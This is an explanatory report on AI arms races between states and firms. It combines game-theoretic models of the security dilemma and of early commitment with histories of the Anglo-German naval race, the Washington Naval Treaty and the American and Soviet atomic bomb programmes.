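# Arms races in transformative AI: why they are hard to stop and how committing early can start them

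## What an arms race is and how game theory describes it

An arms race is a competition in which each side builds up mainly because the other does. The usual examples are fleets and missiles, but since the mid-2010s generals, politicians and company heads have also applied the term to artificial intelligence, mostly with the United States and China in mind. They fear that a rival will build very powerful AI first. A government or company that acts on this fear may commit to winning before it knows whether anyone else is racing, and the rival may start racing in response. This raises the questions of when an early lead backfires and what stops rivals from slowing down once they have begun.

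The AI they compete for goes by several names. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence far exceeds the best of them. People use these terms loosely. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, an essay collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), contributors chose their own definitions of AGI, and most settled on a system that does a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level with some autonomy. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower every rival. AGI might not give anyone a decisive advantage, and much of the disagreement about racing is about whether it would.

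### Whether AI competition has a finishing line

An arms race has no fixed end point, unlike the race to the Moon, which ended when astronauts landed there. A fleet's value depends on how it compares with the other side's fleet, so next year's building can cancel this year's lead. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 used the race to the Moon as its model, with one comparison beginning "Just like we won the space race". Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Washington's strategy rests on the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent strategic advantage, a belief Graylin doubts is sound.

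Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reject it outright. They argue that knowledge about AI leaks through published papers, staff who change employers, espionage, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A leader who speeds up therefore often speeds up its followers too. They admit that leads in advanced chip-making machines and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and on craft knowledge that nobody can copy from a paper. The best case for a lasting lead in AI is that a system able to improve itself would turn a small head start into a large one. They answer that returns usually diminish, that chips and electricity would become the limit, and that the follower would soon enter the same cycle of self-improvement.

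That answer is a forecast, and even if it is correct, a lead of a few months may be enough to win if its holder can use that time to disable the rival. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge this, writing that the only lasting victory would come from conquering the competitor, destroying its capacity for AI research or threatening it with annihilation. So AI competition has a finishing line only if a decisive advantage is possible. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks it unlikely that AGI could provide such an advantage against a state with a well-protected nuclear arsenal. An attacker could not rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep its systems off any network. Karl Mueller's essay in the same volume adds that leaders act on what they believe about the technology,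 so a false belief in a finishing line can also drive a race.

The word "arms" is also disputed. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) applied Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which an arms race requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more rivals at once. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and arms-race growth above 10 percent, sometimes as high as 25. Scharre compared this standard with an estimate that the 2020 American defence budget included $5 billion for AI research, about 0.7 percent of the total. That estimate is too old to show whether military AI spending meets the standard in 2026. Scharre also argued that AI is more like electricity than a missile and that most of the money goes into things other than weapons, an objection that has held up better. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* similarly describes the leading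 firms as motivated by profit.

The broader definition, however, depends on motive. A data centre is part of an arms race if its owner builds it mainly because a rival is building one, but not if the owner would have built it anyway to sell software. AI competition involves both motives, so it is a mixed case. Scharre denies that there is an AI arms race but still thinks that states competing over military AI face a security dilemma. The security dilemma is the more useful concept for the questions in this report.

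### The security dilemma

The term "security dilemma" comes from Herz (1950), *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Groups that live side by side with no authority above them must each worry about being attacked. Even if none of them wants to conquer another, each gathers power to be safe, which makes the others less safe and leads them to prepare for the worst too.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained why the problem is much worse between states than between neighbours. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but a navy built to protect one state's trade can also cut off the trade of others. Leaders can also make the problem worse by misreading their rivals. If they think their own peaceful aims are obvious, they see no innocent reason for a rival to object to their weapons, so they treat the objection as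 proof of hostility. Jervis still thought reassurance could be a mistake, because some rivals really are aggressors and will use the time it gives them.

Jervis argues that two variables determine how severe the dilemma is. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If 50 cents of defence offsets a dollar of the other side's forces, one extra dollar sets off replies of 50 cents, 25 cents and so on, and the total stays below two dollars. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50 of defence, the replies grow without limit, from $1.50 to $2.25 to $3.38 and so on. An advantage for attack also rewards striking first, so a state in a crisis cannot safely wait for clear evidence of the other side's intentions.

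The other variable is whether observers can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Fixed forts, for example, cannot be used to invade another country. When states can protect themselves with clearly defensive measures like these, peaceful governments can recognise one another, get warning if a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons, and agree to ban weapons that are useful mainly for attack.

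Jervis combined the variables to describe four worlds. If attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive preparations look alike, the world is "doubly dangerous", since even contented states must arm and behave like aggressors. If preparations look alike but defence has the advantage, the security dilemma is milder, and states with moderate demands can all be tolerably safe. If attack has the advantage but offensive preparations can be told apart from defensive ones, there is no security dilemma, though there are still aggressors. If defence has the advantage and preparations can be told apart, the world is "doubly stable".

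It is hard to tell whether AI is meant for attack or defence. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that its military and civilian uses are so closely integrated, and often so nearly identical, that inspectors could not tell them apart without looking into a state's military and economic secrets. An observer who cannot tell whether a data centre serves an army can hardly tell whether it serves attack or defence. Whether AI favours attack or defence is harder still to judge. A superintelligence that could disarm every rival would give attack an overwhelming edge. If Fearon is right, nuclear retaliation still rules that out, and Jervis counted secure nuclear retaliation as equivalent to strong defence.

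### Three games

In a simple game theory model of an arms race, two sides each choose whether to race or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. A number represents how much each outcome is worth to each side. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Three games cover most of the argument about AI, and they differ only in how the sides rank the four outcomes.

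| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival holds back | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, on average, and holding back is worth 3*p*. Racing is better by 1 + *p*, which is always positive. Both sides therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. More trust would not help, because a side that was certain its rival would hold back would still get 2 more by racing.

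Restraint can last if the sides play repeatedly. Suppose that each threatens to race forever after the first breach, and that each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *δ* of the same payoff now. Lasting restraint is then worth 3/(1 − *δ*), while a breach is worth 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint is at least as good when *δ* is one half or more. But if a side can win a decisive advantage by racing for one round while the other holds back, the loser has no later round in which to punish the winner, so the threat no longer deters a breach.

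The trust dilemma is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. Both sides prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so restraint is better when *p* is greater than one third. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Some strategists consider the pursuit of superintelligence a trust dilemma because they think winning the race would be worse than nobody racing.

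How much trust restraint requires depends heavily on what happens to the side that is cheated. Jervis thought fear of being exploited was the strongest force behind the security dilemma. If the payoff for holding back alone is −5 instead of 0, as it might be when the rival stands to gain a decisive advantage, the required probability that the rival will also hold back rises from one third to three quarters, though both sides want peace as much as before. Once both are racing, stopping alone lowers a side's payoff from 1 to 0, or to −5, which is a large part of why slowing down is hard even for rivals who would both like to. Jervis proposed inspection and dividing one large bargain into many small ones, so that a cheated party loses little at each step, but neither remedy guarantees what a later government will want.

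Doubt about a rival's intentions can undo restraint even where real hostility is rare. Baliga and Sjöström (2009) explain how in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*. Each side knows its own payoffs but not the other's, and a few possible rivals would race no matter what. Fear of facing one of them leads the sides that were only just willing to hold back to race in self-defence, which gives the next most nervous a reason to race, and so on. In an invented example, one possible rival in six always races, and the others tolerate some risk of facing a racer, with tolerances spread evenly from zero to five sixths. At first, a sixth race. Those who tolerate less than a one-sixth risk then join them, which brings the share to a third, and the same reasoning raises it to a half, two thirds, five sixths and finally everyone. Sides that would hold back no matter what start a spiral in the opposite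 direction. If one in eight always races, one in eight never does, and the tolerances of the rest are spread evenly from zero to one, the process stops with half of them racing.

In chicken, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both sides. The game fits a race with a severe shared hazard, meaning a risk of catastrophe that falls on every competitor, whoever causes it. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, racing is worth 5*p* and holding back is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. The threshold is again one third, but now a side should race if the rival is more than one third likely to hold back. In each of the two stable outcomes, one side races and the other gives way, and each side wants the other to give way. In a third equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each holding back one time in three. Both then race in four cases out of nine, so a danger that everybody recognises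 does not by itself prevent the race.

### What an early commitment does to a rival

An early commitment is a visible and costly decision to get ahead, made before it is clear that a rival is racing. Thomas Schelling, whose work on bargaining founded much of this field, described a strategic move as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) starts from this description. The effect of an early commitment depends on how the rival responds to it.

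In chicken, a rival that knows the other side will race gets 0 by racing and 1 by holding back, so it holds back and the committed side gets 5. Economists found the same effect, called discouragement, in patent races, where a firm that has fallen too far behind gives up. In the trust dilemma, a rival facing the same commitment gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races. The committed side made its commitment in order to win, but it has provoked a race and gets 1 when it could have had 5. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival would race with or without the commitment.

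A binding commitment to restraint has the opposite effects. In the trust dilemma it secures a payoff of 5, because the rival's best reply is to hold back too. In chicken the rival's best reply is to race, which leaves the restrained side with 1.

Economists call actions strategic complements when more aggression from one side makes the other more inclined to be aggressive, and strategic substitutes when it makes the other more inclined to give way. The distinction matters for talk as well as spending. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of an AI race creates the security dilemma it claims to describe. In Baliga and Sjöström's model in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, a hawkish outsider's public message can make both sides more hawkish if their actions are complements, but not if they are substitutes.

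Whether one side's aggression encourages or discourages the other's depends on the stakes. In the 2019 model by Baliga and Sjöström, two players share a territory and either may demand more of it. Their actions are complements, meaning that aggression encourages aggression, when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise they are substitutes, and aggression discourages it. The enormous damage from a war over AI would then seem to make discouragement likelier, but this inference has two problems. First, greater damage can make conflict more frequent, since each player expects the other to back down and both may commit before either sees what the other has done. Second, the result assumes that a player who holds back can always avoid the fight by conceding. Baliga and Sjöström note that if players fear a surprise attack instead, high damage and a large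 first-mover advantage can make actions complements. The threat from a rival close to a decisive advantage in AI looks more like a surprise attack than a demand for territory.

A leader may well not know which game it is in. If the only possibilities are chicken and the trust dilemma, with the payoffs above, committing to race yields 5 in chicken and 1 in the trust dilemma, while committing to restraint yields 1 in chicken and 5 in the trust dilemma. Committing to race therefore has the higher expected payoff only if chicken is more likely than the trust dilemma.

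## 1898 to 1936: the Anglo-German naval race and the Washington Naval Treaty

In 1898 Britain had the largest navy in the world and Germany had a modest one. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office, set out to expand the German fleet by law. The Navy Law of 1898 and its successor of 1900 fixed the number of battleships Germany would own and the age at which it would replace each one. German shipyards knew their orders years ahead, and the Reichstag, the German parliament, lost most of its power to cut the programme from one budget to the next.

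Tirpitz wanted Germany to have two capital ships (the largest armoured warships) for every three British ones, according to Bönker (2015) in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*. Many naval strategists of the time believed that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent had an even chance in battle. Even if Britain won, its losses might leave it exposed to France and Russia. Tirpitz reasoned that British governments would see this, avoid war and accept Germany as an equal world power.

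But until the fleet reached that strength, Britain could destroy it. Tirpitz called these years the "danger zone" and did not want to bargain with Britain until they were over. Several British editors did discuss in print a surprise attack on the new ships, and Admiral John Fisher, who became head of the Royal Navy in 1904, favoured one.

Tirpitz was in effect betting that the two countries were in a game of chicken, in which one side gives way when it sees that its rival is committed. He was also betting that Britain would keep quarrelling with France and Russia, leave its ships scattered around the world, and lack the money or will to outbuild Germany by a wide margin.

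### Britain's response

Britain was slow to respond to Tirpitz's naval buildup. Its naval budget rose from £23.8 million in 1898 to £36.9 million in 1904, but Skold (2023), in *The Race with No Finish Line*, attributes this mainly to an older rule that the Royal Navy had to match the next two largest navies combined. Bönker likewise finds that France and Russia shaped British naval planning until well after 1906.

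Britain began with diplomacy, settling its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Neither agreement was a formal alliance, and British ministers disagreed about whether the French one was aimed at Germany. But together the agreements removed the two enemies that Tirpitz had counted on to make Britain cautious. Fisher also scrapped or laid up old ships and brought modern ones home from distant stations. By 1912 the French fleet was covering the Mediterranean while Britain concentrated its battleships in the North Sea. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy from 1911, later wrote that Germany's shipbuilding had brought together the coalition that defeated it (quoted in International Churchill Society, 2015).

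### The Dreadnought and the scare of 1909

Fisher's best-known decision was to build HMS *Dreadnought*, launched in February 1906. Earlier battleships usually carried four heavy guns and a mixture of lighter ones. The *Dreadnought* carried ten 12-inch guns and could steam at 21 knots, while older battleships managed about 14 in practice. It cost only £181,000 more than its predecessor. Navies soon measured their strength in "dreadnoughts", and older battleships counted for much less.

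Britain owned more of those older battleships than anyone else. Critics have argued ever since that Fisher threw away a lead built up over decades and let Germany start again almost level with Britain. A leader can lose ground this way when its own innovation devalues the advantage it has accumulated.

The reply is that other countries were about to build such ships anyway. In March 1905, seven months before Britain laid down the *Dreadnought*, the US Congress authorised two battleships with a main armament of only heavy guns. Japan began the *Satsuma* that May with a similar design, though a shortage of guns forced it to finish the ship with a mixed armament. If the old fleet was going to lose its value in any case, Britain could only choose whether to be first or second to build the new type.

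Britain benefited from being first. It had built the *Dreadnought* in about a year, while German yards needed 42 months for a ship, or 35 in a crash programme. Tirpitz's new ships cost twice as much as the old ones and were too big for the Kiel Canal, which linked Germany's two coasts, so Germany had to widen it. Skold concludes that the *Dreadnought* ruined Tirpitz's plans. But the critics' fear nearly came true, because Britain slackened once it had the lead. In 1908 it cut its programme to two ships, and a new German law raised Germany's rate from three a year to four.

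That winter British naval intelligence forecast that Germany would nearly match Britain within a few years, with 13 dreadnoughts to Britain's 16. It also learned that Tirpitz was placing contracts ahead of the legal timetable. Tirpitz hid this even from the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, so that Bülow could truthfully tell the British he knew nothing about it. The published timetable could reassure Britain about how many German ships to expect only if Tirpitz kept to it. Once the British suspected he was not doing so, they had to plan for what German yards could build instead of what the law allowed.

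The Admiralty asked for six new ships. Ministers who wanted the money for old-age pensions offered four, and the Navy League campaigned for eight. The prime minister, Herbert Asquith, secured four at once and four more if later intelligence justified them, and Britain eventually built all eight. In 1910 the government adopted an unofficial rule that the Royal Navy should be 60 percent stronger than the German fleet, which meant 38 dreadnoughts against an expected 24.

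Britain could also raise the money more easily than Germany. World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race* reports that annual British naval spending rose from £31.5 million to £50 million. The government raised taxes to pay for both ships and pensions, overcoming opposition from the House of Lords. In Germany, the Reichstag rejected an inheritance tax intended to pay for the fleet, and Bülow lost office. The German building rate fell to about two ships a year.

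When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers in service or under construction. Germany had 26, or 58 percent of the British total, short of the two-thirds Tirpitz had wanted. The programme had still made Germany the world's second naval power, but Germany had lost freedom of manoeuvre, since Britain now stood with France and Russia and kept its main fleet across the North Sea. The Churchill Archives Centre doubts that the race had a clear winner, because Germany had forced Britain to spend heavily on ships it would not otherwise have built.

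### Why Germany did not turn back

As Bönker points out, by 1909 well-informed people in both countries could see that Germany would not catch up. But slowing the programme was hard because it meant amending a navy law that Tirpitz had presented as the minimum for German security. It would also have left Germany with a fleet strong enough to alarm Britain but too weak to deter it. Shipbuilders depended on the orders, and navy leagues, parties and newspapers had turned the fleet into a symbol of national standing. Tirpitz also had enough influence with the emperor to block any agreement that the chancellor might reach.

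Britain faced the same kind of political pressures, but the two governments also wanted different things from a deal. Britain wanted to keep its naval superiority at lower cost, while Germany was willing to limit its fleet in exchange for a promise that Britain would stay out of a war on the continent.

Richard Haldane, the British war minister, visited Berlin on 8 and 9 February 1912, but his mission failed because of this difference. The London financier Ernest Cassel and the German shipping magnate Albert Ballin had arranged the contacts that led to the visit. Britain asked Germany to accept British naval superiority and not to enlarge its building programme, and to slow it if possible. In return, Britain offered help with German colonial ambitions and a mutual promise not to join in aggression against each other. Haldane's diary, now in the Churchill Archives Centre, records talks on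 the balance of power, the two fleets and territory in Africa.

The new chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted an agreement, but he asked for a pledge of unconditional neutrality. Haldane refused, because under such a pledge Britain would have had to stand aside while Germany crushed France. Tirpitz had drafted another navy law that added three ships, and he would only offer to delay starting the first from 1912 to 1913. Over the following weeks Britain offered to promise not to make or join an unprovoked attack on Germany, but the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, would not include the word "neutrality". Germany then published the new law, and the talks ended without a deal.

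Tirpitz later claimed that he would have given up the whole law for a sound neutrality treaty. Even if he would have, the exchange was a bad one for Britain. Germany could resume building whenever it liked, but if it defeated France while Britain stayed neutral, a few idle years in German shipyards would not restore France's position. Some historians put more of the blame for the failure of the talks on British inflexibility. Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance, since neither side would accept a disadvantage.

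After the mission, Churchill announced that Britain would build two ships for every extra one Germany laid down. The threat was credible because Britain, which depended on imported food and overseas trade, had more to lose at sea than Germany. Grey said publicly that colonial disputes could be settled but that sea power had become a matter of survival. Tirpitz's bet failed because giving way to a committed rival was worse for Britain than an expensive race.

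The rivalry had eased by 1913, as Germany turned back to its army. Bönker concludes that the naval race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, though it left the two countries with much less trust in each other.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing down the causes of war as equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Let *x* and *y* be the arms of two rivals. Richardson assumed that each side arms faster when the other has more, slows down as the cost of its own arms rises, and has a fixed grievance or ambition that pushes it to arm whatever the other does. The rates of change are then

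d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

where *k* and *l* measure each side's reaction to the other, *a* and *b* the burden of cost, and *g* and *h* the grievances. Arms stop changing when both rates are zero, so that *x* = (*ky* + *g*)/*a* and *y* = (*lx* + *h*)/*b*. Substituting each into the other gives the levels at which the two sides balance:

*x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*lg* + *ah*)/(*ab* − *kl*)

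Whether the rivals reach this balance depends on how strongly each responds to the other's increases. If the first side adds one unit and keeps it, the second eventually adds *l*/*b*, and the first responds by adding *k*/*a* times that amount. Each full round multiplies the original increase by *kl*/*ab*. If *ab* is greater than *kl*, the responses shrink and the race levels off, as with the 50-cent replies in Jervis's account of the security dilemma. If *kl* is greater than *ab*, the responses grow without limit in the model.

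Suppose both sides have a reaction of 0.8, a cost of 1 and a grievance of 10. Then *ab* is 1 and *kl* is 0.64, so the race is stable, and each side settles at (10 + 8)/0.36 = 50. If the first side's grievance then rises to 20, perhaps because a more ambitious government takes office, its level rises to 28/0.36, or about 78, and its rival's to 26/0.36, or about 72. The first side has added about 28 units to gain a lead of less than 6. Had the rival stayed at 50, the first side would have settled at 60 and led by 10.

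The timing makes this worse. If the coefficients are yearly rates, the first side gains nearly all of its lead in the first two years, by which time the levels are about 61 and 56. Both levels then keep rising for many years, with almost all of each side's further spending offset by the other's.

If both reactions are 1.2 instead of 0.8, each side's response to the other's arms outweighs the restraining effect of cost. With grievances of 10 again and no arms at the start, each side has about 86 units after five years and 319 after ten. Two sides that bear each other goodwill can still race. With the same reactions and grievances of −10, meaning that both sides are content, their arms balance at 50 units each, but the balance is unstable. Both sides disarm if they start below that level and race if they start above it, although neither wants anything from the other. *Richardsonian Models of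 War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Richardson's view that much of what people condemn as aggressive intent "is really only defensiveness".

How to stop a race also depends on what drives it. In the model, if both sides scrap all their weapons but their grievances remain, they start building again at once. If each side responds to the gap between the two arsenals rather than to the size of its rival's arsenal, the race always settles, however strong the reaction. With a reaction of 0.8 and the other values from the first example, both sides would settle at 10 instead of 50.

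Richardson tested the model on the military budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined spending was £199.2 million in 1909, £204.8 million in 1910, £214.9 million in 1911, £238.7 million in 1912 and £289 million in 1913. If the two blocs have equal reactions and equal costs, the model predicts that the yearly increase will rise in a straight line with the total. The data fit such a line almost perfectly, with a slope of about 0.73, which implies a strongly unstable race. On this line, the yearly increase is zero when the total is about £195 million, just under the 1909 figure.

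The fit is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only four points, and adding the budgets together hides which country was reacting to which. German spending hardly changed from 1909 to 1911, and then Germany accounted for more than half of the last and largest increase. The data do not include Britain. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, adds that pressure from each country's own arms industry, or a threat from a third country, could produce the same accelerating growth even if the rivals were not reacting to each other.

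Later tests have not done much better. Smith finds only limited evidence that stable equations of this kind describe real rivalries, and the results depend on how analysts measure arms and which other variables they include. The equations seemed to fit India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern appears to have broken down around the time both became openly nuclear powers.

The model also leaves out much that mattered in the naval race. It has no fixed budget limit, such as the one the Reichstag imposed, and no invention like the *Dreadnought* that devalues existing arms. Its rivals do not bargain, plan or anticipate a reply, and they respond to the weapons that exist, whereas Britain in 1909 responded to ships it expected. Richardson knew this and said the equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". These omissions make the model a poor tool for forecasting.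 It is still useful for showing how much of a gain a rival's reply can cancel, and why the strength of the reply matters more than the initial grievance in determining whether a race grows without limit.

### How the Washington treaty stopped a battleship race

Another naval race followed the war, among the victors. The United States was working through a programme of ten battleships and six battlecruisers. Japan planned eight of each, and Britain ordered four very large battlecruisers in 1921. That November the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships that each country should scrap, beginning with America's own. He listed 66 ships, built or unfinished, totalling nearly 1.9 million tons.

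On 6 February 1922 the five main naval powers signed a treaty that kept most of this plan. It limited the capital ships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy to a ratio of 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75, or 525,000 tons each for the first two, 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, none of them could begin a new battleship for ten years. After that a navy could replace a ship only when it was 20 years old, and no new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The US Navy stopped work on the battleship *Washington*, which was already afloat, and sank it as a target in 1924.

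Money was a large part of the reason. Japan was spending close to a third of its national budget on its navy, Britain had war debts, and Congress was reluctant to pay for the rest of the American programme. The United States could have outbuilt the others if it had chosen to, so Britain and Japan had good reason to prefer a fixed ratio to an open race.

Battleships were also easy to count. Each took years to build, in one of the few yards that could handle a hull and armour of that size. A government that secretly started several would probably have been found out long before the ships could fight, so the powers managed without inspectors. Negotiators of the later nuclear treaties also looked for large objects they could count.

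The ratio was harder to agree on. Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage but accepted 60. American codebreakers had been reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew Tokyo would give way if pressed. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their island bases in the western Pacific. Without such bases, an American fleet would arrive far from its supplies and repair yards, so the smaller Japanese fleet could still defend its home waters. In Jervis's terms, the bargain shifted the advantage towards defence, so each side could be fairly safe at the agreed levels.

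At the same conference, Britain, Japan, France and the United States had also signed a separate political treaty, promising to consult one another over the Pacific. It replaced Britain's alliance with Japan, which had worried Washington. In 1912, by contrast, Britain could not have made the political promise that Germany wanted without losing its understanding with France.

Competition moved to ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Cruisers, which were smaller and faster than battleships, were limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but a country could build as many as it wanted. The navies began building cruisers to the maximum size as standard. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this buildup. Britain wanted many light cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer and heavier ones for long voyages across the Pacific, so no single number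 suited both. France and Italy declined to take part.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 also limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan, and it extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. In Japan it deepened a split between naval officers who supported the treaties and others who saw the country's lower ratio as a humiliation. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, a few months after the government signed the treaty, and opponents of the treaties later gained control of the navy.

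Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the Washington treaty expired on 31 December 1936. The following year Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit. Its designers had started work while the treaty was still in force, and Japan hid the ship so well that American intelligence badly underestimated its size and the calibre of its guns.

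## 1939 to 1961: American crash programmes against rivals who were not racing

American intelligence underestimated the *Yamato*, but three times between 1939 and 1961, American experts made the opposite mistake. They believed that an enemy was building a powerful weapon much faster than it was, and the United States started or enlarged its own programme in response. They feared a German atomic bomb, then a Soviet fleet of long-range bombers, then a Soviet force of intercontinental missiles. Germany and the Soviet Union did work on these weapons, but on a far smaller scale than the Americans believed.

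### The atomic bomb

In the winter of 1938–39 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, helped by the exiled Austrian physicist Lise Meitner, discovered that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it. This process, fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. On 24 April 1939 another German chemist, Paul Harteck, wrote to the War Ministry about fission's military possibilities, as Schaaf (2025) recounts in *Heisenberg, Hitler and the "Uranium Club"*. The German army then set up a research group.

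Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for Britain and then America, feared this. He helped write the letter of 2 August 1939 in which Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. The evidence about Germany was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and physicists in Berlin were repeating American experiments. Einstein asked for faster research, a supply of ore and regular contact between physicists and the government. The letter at first led only to a committee and a few thousand dollars.

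The large programme came more than two years later and owed at least as much to a British calculation. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium instead of tons. The British government's MAUD committee confirmed in July 1941 that about 25 pounds would be enough. Roosevelt heard of this in October and approved further work. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, he gave tentative approval for a bomb in January 1942 and final approval that December. The British result also made the fear of Germany more reasonable, since German physicists might have made the same calculation.

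The American programme, the Manhattan Project, built uranium plants in Tennessee, plutonium reactors in Washington state and a weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, puts the cost at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, against an original estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In its peak year the project took 0.4 percent of American output and 1 percent of federal spending. The Service gives the peak year as 1946, but the two percentages imply federal spending of about 40 percent of national output, which matches the fiscal year that ended in June 1945. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the United States investing so much without credible reports of a German project.

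Germany had by then decided against a comparable effort. Walker judges that the two countries had achieved similar results until the summer of 1942. But in late 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled, German army officials concluded that uranium research could not affect the outcome of the war and passed it to a civilian council. The physicist Werner Heisenberg kept the research going partly by telling political leaders that the Americans were probably working on the same thing. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Heisenberg what resources a bomb would need. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the physicists were not serious. They expected a bomb to take three or four years, and German industry had no labour or materials to spare. Research on a reactor continued, but no German reactor sustained a chain reaction.

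In November 1944 an American scientific mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no large bomb programme, but work at Los Alamos did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team there, had joined because he thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using a bomb, as he explained in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Rotblat, 2001). In March 1944 he had heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left on Christmas Eve. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of spying, and although he refuted it, they insisted that he not tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

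Many of those colleagues had also joined because of Germany. *Rotblat Account* lists the reasons they gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The original justification had ceased to apply about eight months before the first test, but by then the project had laboratories and factories, and Japan was still undefeated.

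Some of the scientists tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan could make a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union impossible to prevent, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016). In July about 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen the terms of surrender and refused them. They warned that if rival powers held such weapons without control, every nation's cities would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". Truman probably did not see the petition before American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August.

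### Why the Soviet Union began its own crash programme

Soviet physicists became interested in fission independently of the Manhattan Project. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, close to the MAUD figure, but the German invasion interrupted their work. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says that a spy in London gave Moscow the MAUD report in October 1941, and Moscow did nothing with it. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the secret police, suspected the report was a trap because the information was so good.

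On 28 September 1942, after reports of German work reached him, Joseph Stalin ordered a small project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. It was still small in May 1945, when Beria and the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, asked for another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb "Problem Number One". The country had just lost 26 or 27 million people, but in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. The programme tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and by 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them finding and mining uranium.

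Espionage accounts for some of this speed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely followed that design. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports that historians had long credited the quick Soviet success to Fuchs and two other spies before identifying a fourth. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built the bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly. Spies could not supply uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where it would get enough. A hundred tons of uranium oxide that Khariton's team found in Germany saved about a year in building the first reactor.

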